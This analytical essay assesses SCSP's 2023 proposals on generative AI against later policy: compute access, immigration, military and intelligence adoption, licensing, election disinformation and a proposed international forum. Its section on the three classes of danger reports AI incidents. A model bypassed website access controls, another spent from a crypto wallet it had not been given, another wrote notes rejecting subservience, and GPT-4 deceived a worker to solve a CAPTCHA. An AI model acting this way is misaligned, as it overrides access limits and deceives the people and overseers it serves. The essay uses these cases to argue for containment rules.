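SCSP's *Building the Generative Economy* asks for $2.6 billion over six years for a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing time in the cloud. The compute used to train leading models had grown about 55 million-fold since 2012, and few universities could afford that much. SCSP was endorsing a plan that a federal task force had already written. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024, partly with computing time that companies donated. The bill to make the programme permanent lapsed a year later.

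SCSP also suggested a registry of very large computing clusters. Seven weeks after the report came out, President Biden ordered companies to report such clusters to the government. Officials had been drafting that order for months, so the report is very unlikely to have been its source. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The proposal to make cloud companies check their customers got as far as a draft rule from the Commerce Department in January 2024. The memo's main request on data was a federal privacy law, which Congress considered in 2024 and then dropped.

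The memo described people as America's most important asset in AI and noted that 65% of the country's top AI companies had at least one immigrant founder. It recommended that Congress raise the annual cap on H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, from 85,000 to 195,000, and create conditional green cards for people who earn science and engineering doctorates at American universities. Policy has since moved further against these requests than against any others in the report. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions from abroad.

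SCSP was less sure how AI would affect jobs, and asked Congress to spend $15–20 million on a national commission on automation. SCSP's task force with NVIDIA has since examined some of the same issues.

### Diplomacy and intelligence

"Platforms Statecraft" is SCSP's name for diplomacy that promotes American and allied technology, including undersea cables, mobile networks, AI models, and technical standards. A platform becomes more useful as more people join it, so SCSP expected undecided countries to side with whoever offered the best package. The State Department would need a new mission and closer cooperation with other agencies, along the lines of the 1986 law that made the armed services work together.

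In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and applications. The programme closely resembles SCSP's proposal, though SCSP put more weight on developing technology jointly with allies. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. The official in charge was Jacob Helberg, whose book *The Wires of War* SCSP cites in its foreign policy memo. Helberg held these views before the report appeared, so the connection suggests that people in this field share an outlook, not that SCSP influenced policy.

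SCSP also imagined that an AI system trained on the State Department's diplomatic cables could become an "unrivaled oracle of information" for negotiators. Joe Wang, SCSP's senior director for foreign policy, told Defense One that the government could use data and tools it already had. The State Department introduced an internal chatbot, StateChat, in 2024, mostly for tasks such as drafting, translating and summarising.

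In its intelligence memo, SCSP called for spy agencies to have generative AI in general use within two years. It wanted them to turn to public information first and use secret sources only for the hardest questions. It advised them to license a leading company's model and add their own data, which would be cheaper than building one. It also wanted a senior official to oversee AI across all 18 agencies, with power over their AI budgets.

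Much of what the report asked for happened on time. Two weeks after the report came out, the CIA disclosed that it was building its own chatbot for searching public information, a project it must have started before the report was published. In 2024, Microsoft gave intelligence agencies a version of GPT-4 cut off from the internet, and the agencies had a chief AI officer, John Beieler.

Large models learn from web pages that contain Americans' personal data, and the law limits how spy agencies may use such data. The memo's most contentious suggestion was to create exemptions from these limits, partly because an adversary could otherwise plant private data in a model to stop the agencies from using it. By contrast, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that personal data in commercial models is itself a security risk, because adversaries can exploit it, and that the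 military should keep its systems separate from such models.

### From Task Force Lima to general military use

SCSP asked the Pentagon for three things. A Defense Experimentation Unit would let troops across the department try AI in a safe test environment and share what they learned. An Automated Orchestration Platform would take a request in plain language, split it into tasks, find the right tools and data, and carry out some of the work itself. SCSP also asked the Pentagon to adapt commercial models to military language and classified data, since the government would struggle to build a leading model of its own.

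Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon had set up a month before the report, finished its work in December 2024. According to the *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*, from the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO), generative AI had uses throughout the department. But military units had trouble expanding their trials, and even the most advanced ones were short of compute. The models made things up, could not explain their answers and had security weaknesses, and testers had few good methods for checking them. The office concluded that leaders should use the technology only where it was well suited. It also recommended more trials, better access to leading models, and closing the task force so that permanent offices could take over.

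That month the Pentagon created an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, similar to the experimentation unit SCSP had proposed, with about $100 million for trials and test environments. But CDAO traces the task force's objectives to an August 2023 memorandum from the deputy secretary of defense, which predates the report, and does not mention SCSP. Anthropic released models for national security agencies in June 2025. In July the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and in December it opened GenAI.mil, a website offering commercial chatbots to its whole workforce. A January 2026 strategy from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth included a network of AI agents for planning and managing battles, a more aggressive version of the orchestration platform SCSP had proposed. Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment.

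SCSP did not consider that a supplier might refuse some military uses. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

### The Iran strikes and the case for going slower

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at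 the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Robert Work started Project Maven in 2017, before he joined NSCAI and SCSP. SCSP wanted the kind of speed Maven offered, and wrote approvingly of AI as a way to make "better informed and faster" decisions.

The case against rapid adoption is that people tend to trust a machine that is usually right, and have less time to check it as the pace rises. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once, so each had longer than that per target, but they could still easily miss an outdated database entry at that pace. Outdated intelligence can also lead to civilian deaths without any AI, as when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after relying on faulty maps and databases.

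SCSP argued that agencies learn what AI can and cannot do only by using it, and that China will not wait. It also wanted staff to learn when to overrule AI. The argument for learning by use is sound for drafting, translation and budgeting, where mistakes usually do little harm and someone can correct them. It is much weaker for targeting, where a mistake may be discovered only after a school has been destroyed. The argument about China depends on how far China's military has got with AI, and there is little public evidence about that.

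The Pentagon's findings on Minab could show whether the AI chose the target, passed on an old error or had no part in the decision. Better training of the kind SCSP proposed might have prevented the strike if people had time to check the target and failed to, but it would not have been enough if the pace left them no time.

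## How the report would govern AI at home and abroad

SCSP wanted existing regulators to govern AI at home, sector by sector. Abroad, it proposed a new forum under the G20, with China as a member, to align countries' rules. The forum was never created. At home, the government's strongest controls in 2026 came from the White House and export law, and they applied to frontier models themselves, which SCSP's plan had mostly left for later.

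### Three classes of danger

The report's three classes of danger are great-power rivalry, misuse and misalignment. Rivalry covers what China might do with the technology and the risk of an unrestrained arms race. Misuse covers criminals, hostile governments, and ordinary people who do harm because they don't understand a tool's limits. SCSP lists bias under both misuse and misalignment, so the classes overlap.

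The weakest part of this scheme is its narrow definition of misalignment as a mismatch between a user's intentions and a model's output, which barely covers an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people running it. That was mostly a theoretical worry in 2023, but OpenAI has since documented real cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 on the company's disclosure page by mid-October. One model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. During a test in June, another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and described the money in its written reasoning as "effectively abandoned".

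Some of the incidents are the sort of factual error that SCSP's definition covers. One model, for example, made up earnings figures for a California county when it could not find them. The wallet payment is different because it helped complete the task. The problem lay in how the model got the result, so anyone who compared the result with the request could have missed it. An automated grader at OpenAI had this trouble with the hospital data, marking some of the model's answers correct without consistently flagging how the model had obtained them.

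The clearest case of a model working against its developer comes from a training run. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that left notes telling itself to feel "no obligation to be subservient". OpenAI found 27 such notes. Because the company decides what to disclose, its list shows that this behaviour happens but not how often.

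There was still a good case for concentrating on nearer dangers in 2023. Few AI systems could act on their own for long, while people were already relying on false answers and criminals were cloning voices. Regulators also find it easier to write rules about harm they can observe. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which SCSP cites, gives some support to both sides. In one test, the model misled a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have a vision impairment. But the testers found it ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources without help.

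*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented many of the 2026 incidents. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, blamed both weak controls and unexpectedly fast progress. SCSP could therefore have kept its near-term focus and still asked for rules on how companies contain models during training and testing. Its domestic plan had little room for such rules because it concentrated on what people use AI for, and many of these incidents happened before the model's release.

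### Regulating AI by its uses

SCSP's *Governance of Generative AI* starts from the idea that AI's risks depend on where people use it. Under this approach, the Food and Drug Administration might evaluate a diagnostic tool, while banking regulators might evaluate a model that decides on loans. These agencies know their industries and already have legal powers, so they could act sooner than a new agency.

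Agencies would concentrate on "highly consequential" uses of AI. White House offices would give them a common method for identifying these, based on a use's possible benefits and harms and how likely and widespread each would be. A tool that advises on parole, for instance, might qualify because its errors could wrongly keep people in prison.

The report would have regulators consider large benefits as well as large harms, which is unusual, and encourage some uses while restraining others. This might stop an agency from blocking a good cancer test out of excessive caution. But it would also make safety regulators responsible for promoting AI, and Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

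SCSP also wanted Congress to make companies disclose information about their commercial models and training data. Later, Congress would consider a central AI authority for problems that cut across sectors or fall between them. Frontier models are an obvious example because the same model can answer medical questions, give tax advice and find flaws in software. In 2023 no regulator was responsible for deciding whether such a model was safe to release. SCSP recognized this gap but set no date for closing it. In November 2023 the Biden administration created an AI Safety Institute, which tests models but has no power to regulate them. The Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

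The sector-by-sector plan also depended on the courts. In a footnote, SCSP warned that judges were weakening federal agencies, which could have "severe impacts on national security". Under the Chevron deference doctrine, courts had since 1984 accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

The ruling matters because SCSP wanted agencies to apply old laws to generative AI. If a company now argues that an old statute does not cover its chatbot, the judge no longer has to defer to the agency's interpretation. SCSP had sensibly advised Congress to build the expertise to write more precise laws. Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion under the ruling, so the argument for a specific AI law is stronger than in 2023.

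### Licensing and the 2026 framework

The main alternative was a licensing system, in which developers would need the government's approval for their most powerful models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested one to the Senate in May 2023. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published their own licensing plan four days before SCSP's report.

Supporters of licensing argue that some dangers come from what a model can do, whatever its intended use. A model that can break into banks is dangerous before any banking regulator has a reason to look at it, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. One practical objection is that officials could not tell whether a developer was complying, but Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier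 models.

Other objections are harder to answer. Licensing favours large companies that can afford the lawyers and withstand the delay, and an American licence does not bind a Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights. Licensing also raises a First Amendment problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections either way.

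President Biden's October 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests and computing clusters, but did not require approval. President Trump later revoked it. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order that PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compared to the Biden requirement, except that taking part was voluntary.

The new order requires officials to develop classified tests of hacking ability and use them to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. Under a clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The White House denied that it was overseeing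 models and called such oversight "government overreach", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

That denial soon became hard to believe. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The government still had not published the framework when Conner wrote in October.

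The government thus has much of the power of a licensing system without the usual safeguards. A licensing law could set criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, but companies now cannot know whether they meet the standard because they have not seen it. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticised the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Export-control decisions are also largely exempt from the usual court review, so the end of Chevron deference does little to restrain them.

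The administration's best defence is that models with dangerous hacking skills arrived before Congress had passed a law to deal with them. It also makes sense to keep the tests secret, since they could show attackers what to try, but there is less reason to hide the rules on who must take part and how officials decide. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that the framework could become the basis for stronger federal oversight. Congress would probably have to write that oversight into law to make it accountable.

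### Disinformation and the 2024 elections

SCSP called disinformation the most immediate threat from generative AI as the 2024 elections approached. It expected foreign troll farms to produce convincing fake text, audio and video in much greater volume. It proposed a voluntary industry code, a federal agency to warn the public about fakes, and technical labels showing whether AI had made or altered content. Twenty technology companies signed a voluntary accord in February 2024, but Congress never chose an agency to issue warnings.

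Generative AI's threat to elections was real but smaller than SCSP expected. In January 2024, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. Such cases remained fairly rare, as far as researchers could tell.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined every case in Wired magazine's database of AI use in elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Some Venezuelan journalists, for example, had used AI presenters to protect themselves from their government. For the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that the cost of making similar content without AI would have been modest.

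The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK's 2024 general election. It found 11 in that year's European Parliament and French elections combined, and no evidence that AI had changed any of the results. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year.

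These counts miss undetected fakes and most of what people share in private messages, and Meta has an interest in a low figure. None measures votes directly. But different methods produced broadly similar results. There is a stronger case that fraud was the most immediate threat. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues.

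Research on persuasion is more worrying, though it concerns conversation more than forgery. Before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

This kind of persuasion works only if people hear out an argument, which is easier to arrange in an experiment than in an election. The companies that run popular chatbots already have people's attention, so their choices matter more than a troll farm's. SCSP's labels for fake images and audio would not help against persuasion by a chatbot, because people already know they are talking to one.

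SCSP also worried that China could use TikTok to collect Americans' data and influence what they saw. It wanted Congress to restrict the app by early 2024 and then develop a broader policy for similar platforms. In April 2024, Congress passed a law that ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's US business or face a ban. The law also allowed the president to act against other apps controlled by foreign adversaries. But the deadline fell in January 2025, and President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. In January 2026, a joint venture took over the US business, and ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20%.

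### A forum with votes for companies

SCSP's main international proposal was the Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR). It would deal with criminal and terrorist uses of AI, serious harm to society such as discrimination, and uses that violate other countries' sovereignty, such as foreign influence operations. SCSP wanted the United States to work with Britain to make the forum a central result of the AI safety summit that Britain was about to host.

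FAIRR would work through soft law, meaning shared standards that countries apply voluntarily. SCSP thought a treaty was unrealistic, partly because American politicians are reluctant to ratify treaties. Members would review one another's regulators, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do for its standards against money laundering. A country with a bad review might lose investment. That pressure works in finance because banks avoid risky countries, but it is less clear that customers would give up a cheap, capable AI model because its home country had failed a review.

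Members would include the G20 countries and any other country that is home to a company with a model above a certain compute threshold. The companies would also vote. Governments together would have twice as many votes as companies, and each government's share would depend on how many qualifying companies it had, with a minimum of one vote.

Suppose the members are the G20's 19 individual countries and the United Arab Emirates, with ten qualifying companies: six American, two Chinese, one French and one Emirati. If the minimum vote means a weight of one, the United States has a weight of six, China two and the other 18 countries one each, for a total of 26. The US government gets 6/26 of the governments' two-thirds, or 15.4% of all votes. Each company gets a tenth of the remaining third, or 3.3%.

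| Country | Government | Its companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.4% | 20.0% | 35.4% |
| China | 5.1% | 6.7% | 11.8% |
| France | 2.6% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| United Arab Emirates | 2.6% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| The other 16 countries together | 41.0% | None | 41.0% |

If companies voted with their governments, the United States would need only France and four other allies for a simple majority. But companies might not, and the six American ones would have more votes than the US government. SCSP wanted governments to stay in charge, and as a group they would, but a single company such as OpenAI would have more votes than most individual governments, including those of India, Germany and Japan.

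The result also depends heavily on the compute threshold. If China had six qualifying companies instead of two, it and the United States would each control 27.6% of the votes. SCSP suggested that Falcon 40B could qualify the United Arab Emirates, although training that model took only about 75% of the compute used for GPT-3, a model from 2020. With a threshold that low, many more Chinese companies would probably qualify today. A government could even gain votes by splitting one large AI company into several.

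### Would China join?

SCSP argued that inviting China would make standards more consistent worldwide and that the forum would then cover enough of the world economy to put pressure on countries outside it. SCSP also thought that China would be less likely to gather other countries around rival rules if it were a member, even if the forum deadlocked. This last argument is weak, because China belonged to the World Bank and still founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016.

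Beijing might have accepted a looser version of FAIRR. It already belongs to the Financial Action Task Force and signed the declaration at Britain's AI summit in November 2023. But it would have had little reason to accept a third of America's votes, or reviews of its regulators by a body that also dealt with influence operations and cyber surveillance. At the United Nations, China has the same vote as America in the General Assembly and can look for support among developing countries. Beijing would have found a consensus rule more attractive, like that of the Financial Stability Board, on which SCSP partly modelled FAIRR, but such a rule would have let any member block a decision.

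No government put FAIRR's design to the test. Countries created or proposed several narrower bodies and agreements instead.

| Initiative | Participants | Main difference from FAIRR |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety summits, from November 2023 | Many governments, including China's, and companies | Declarations and a scientific report, with no peer review |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Mostly European governments, with the United States among the signatories | A binding treaty |
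| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU, without China | Technical work on testing models |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue, August 2025 | All UN members can join the dialogue | Advice and discussion, with no votes for companies |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2025 | China proposed it, with headquarters in Shanghai | Chinese leadership |

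China's proposal is close to the rival grouping SCSP feared. SCSP paid less attention to the chance that the United States would not take part. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the joint declaration on AI, but the United States and Britain refused. That September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations that America rejected centralised international control of AI. FAIRR could not have imposed binding rules, so it might have survived that objection, but only if the United States had been willing to let other countries review its regulators.
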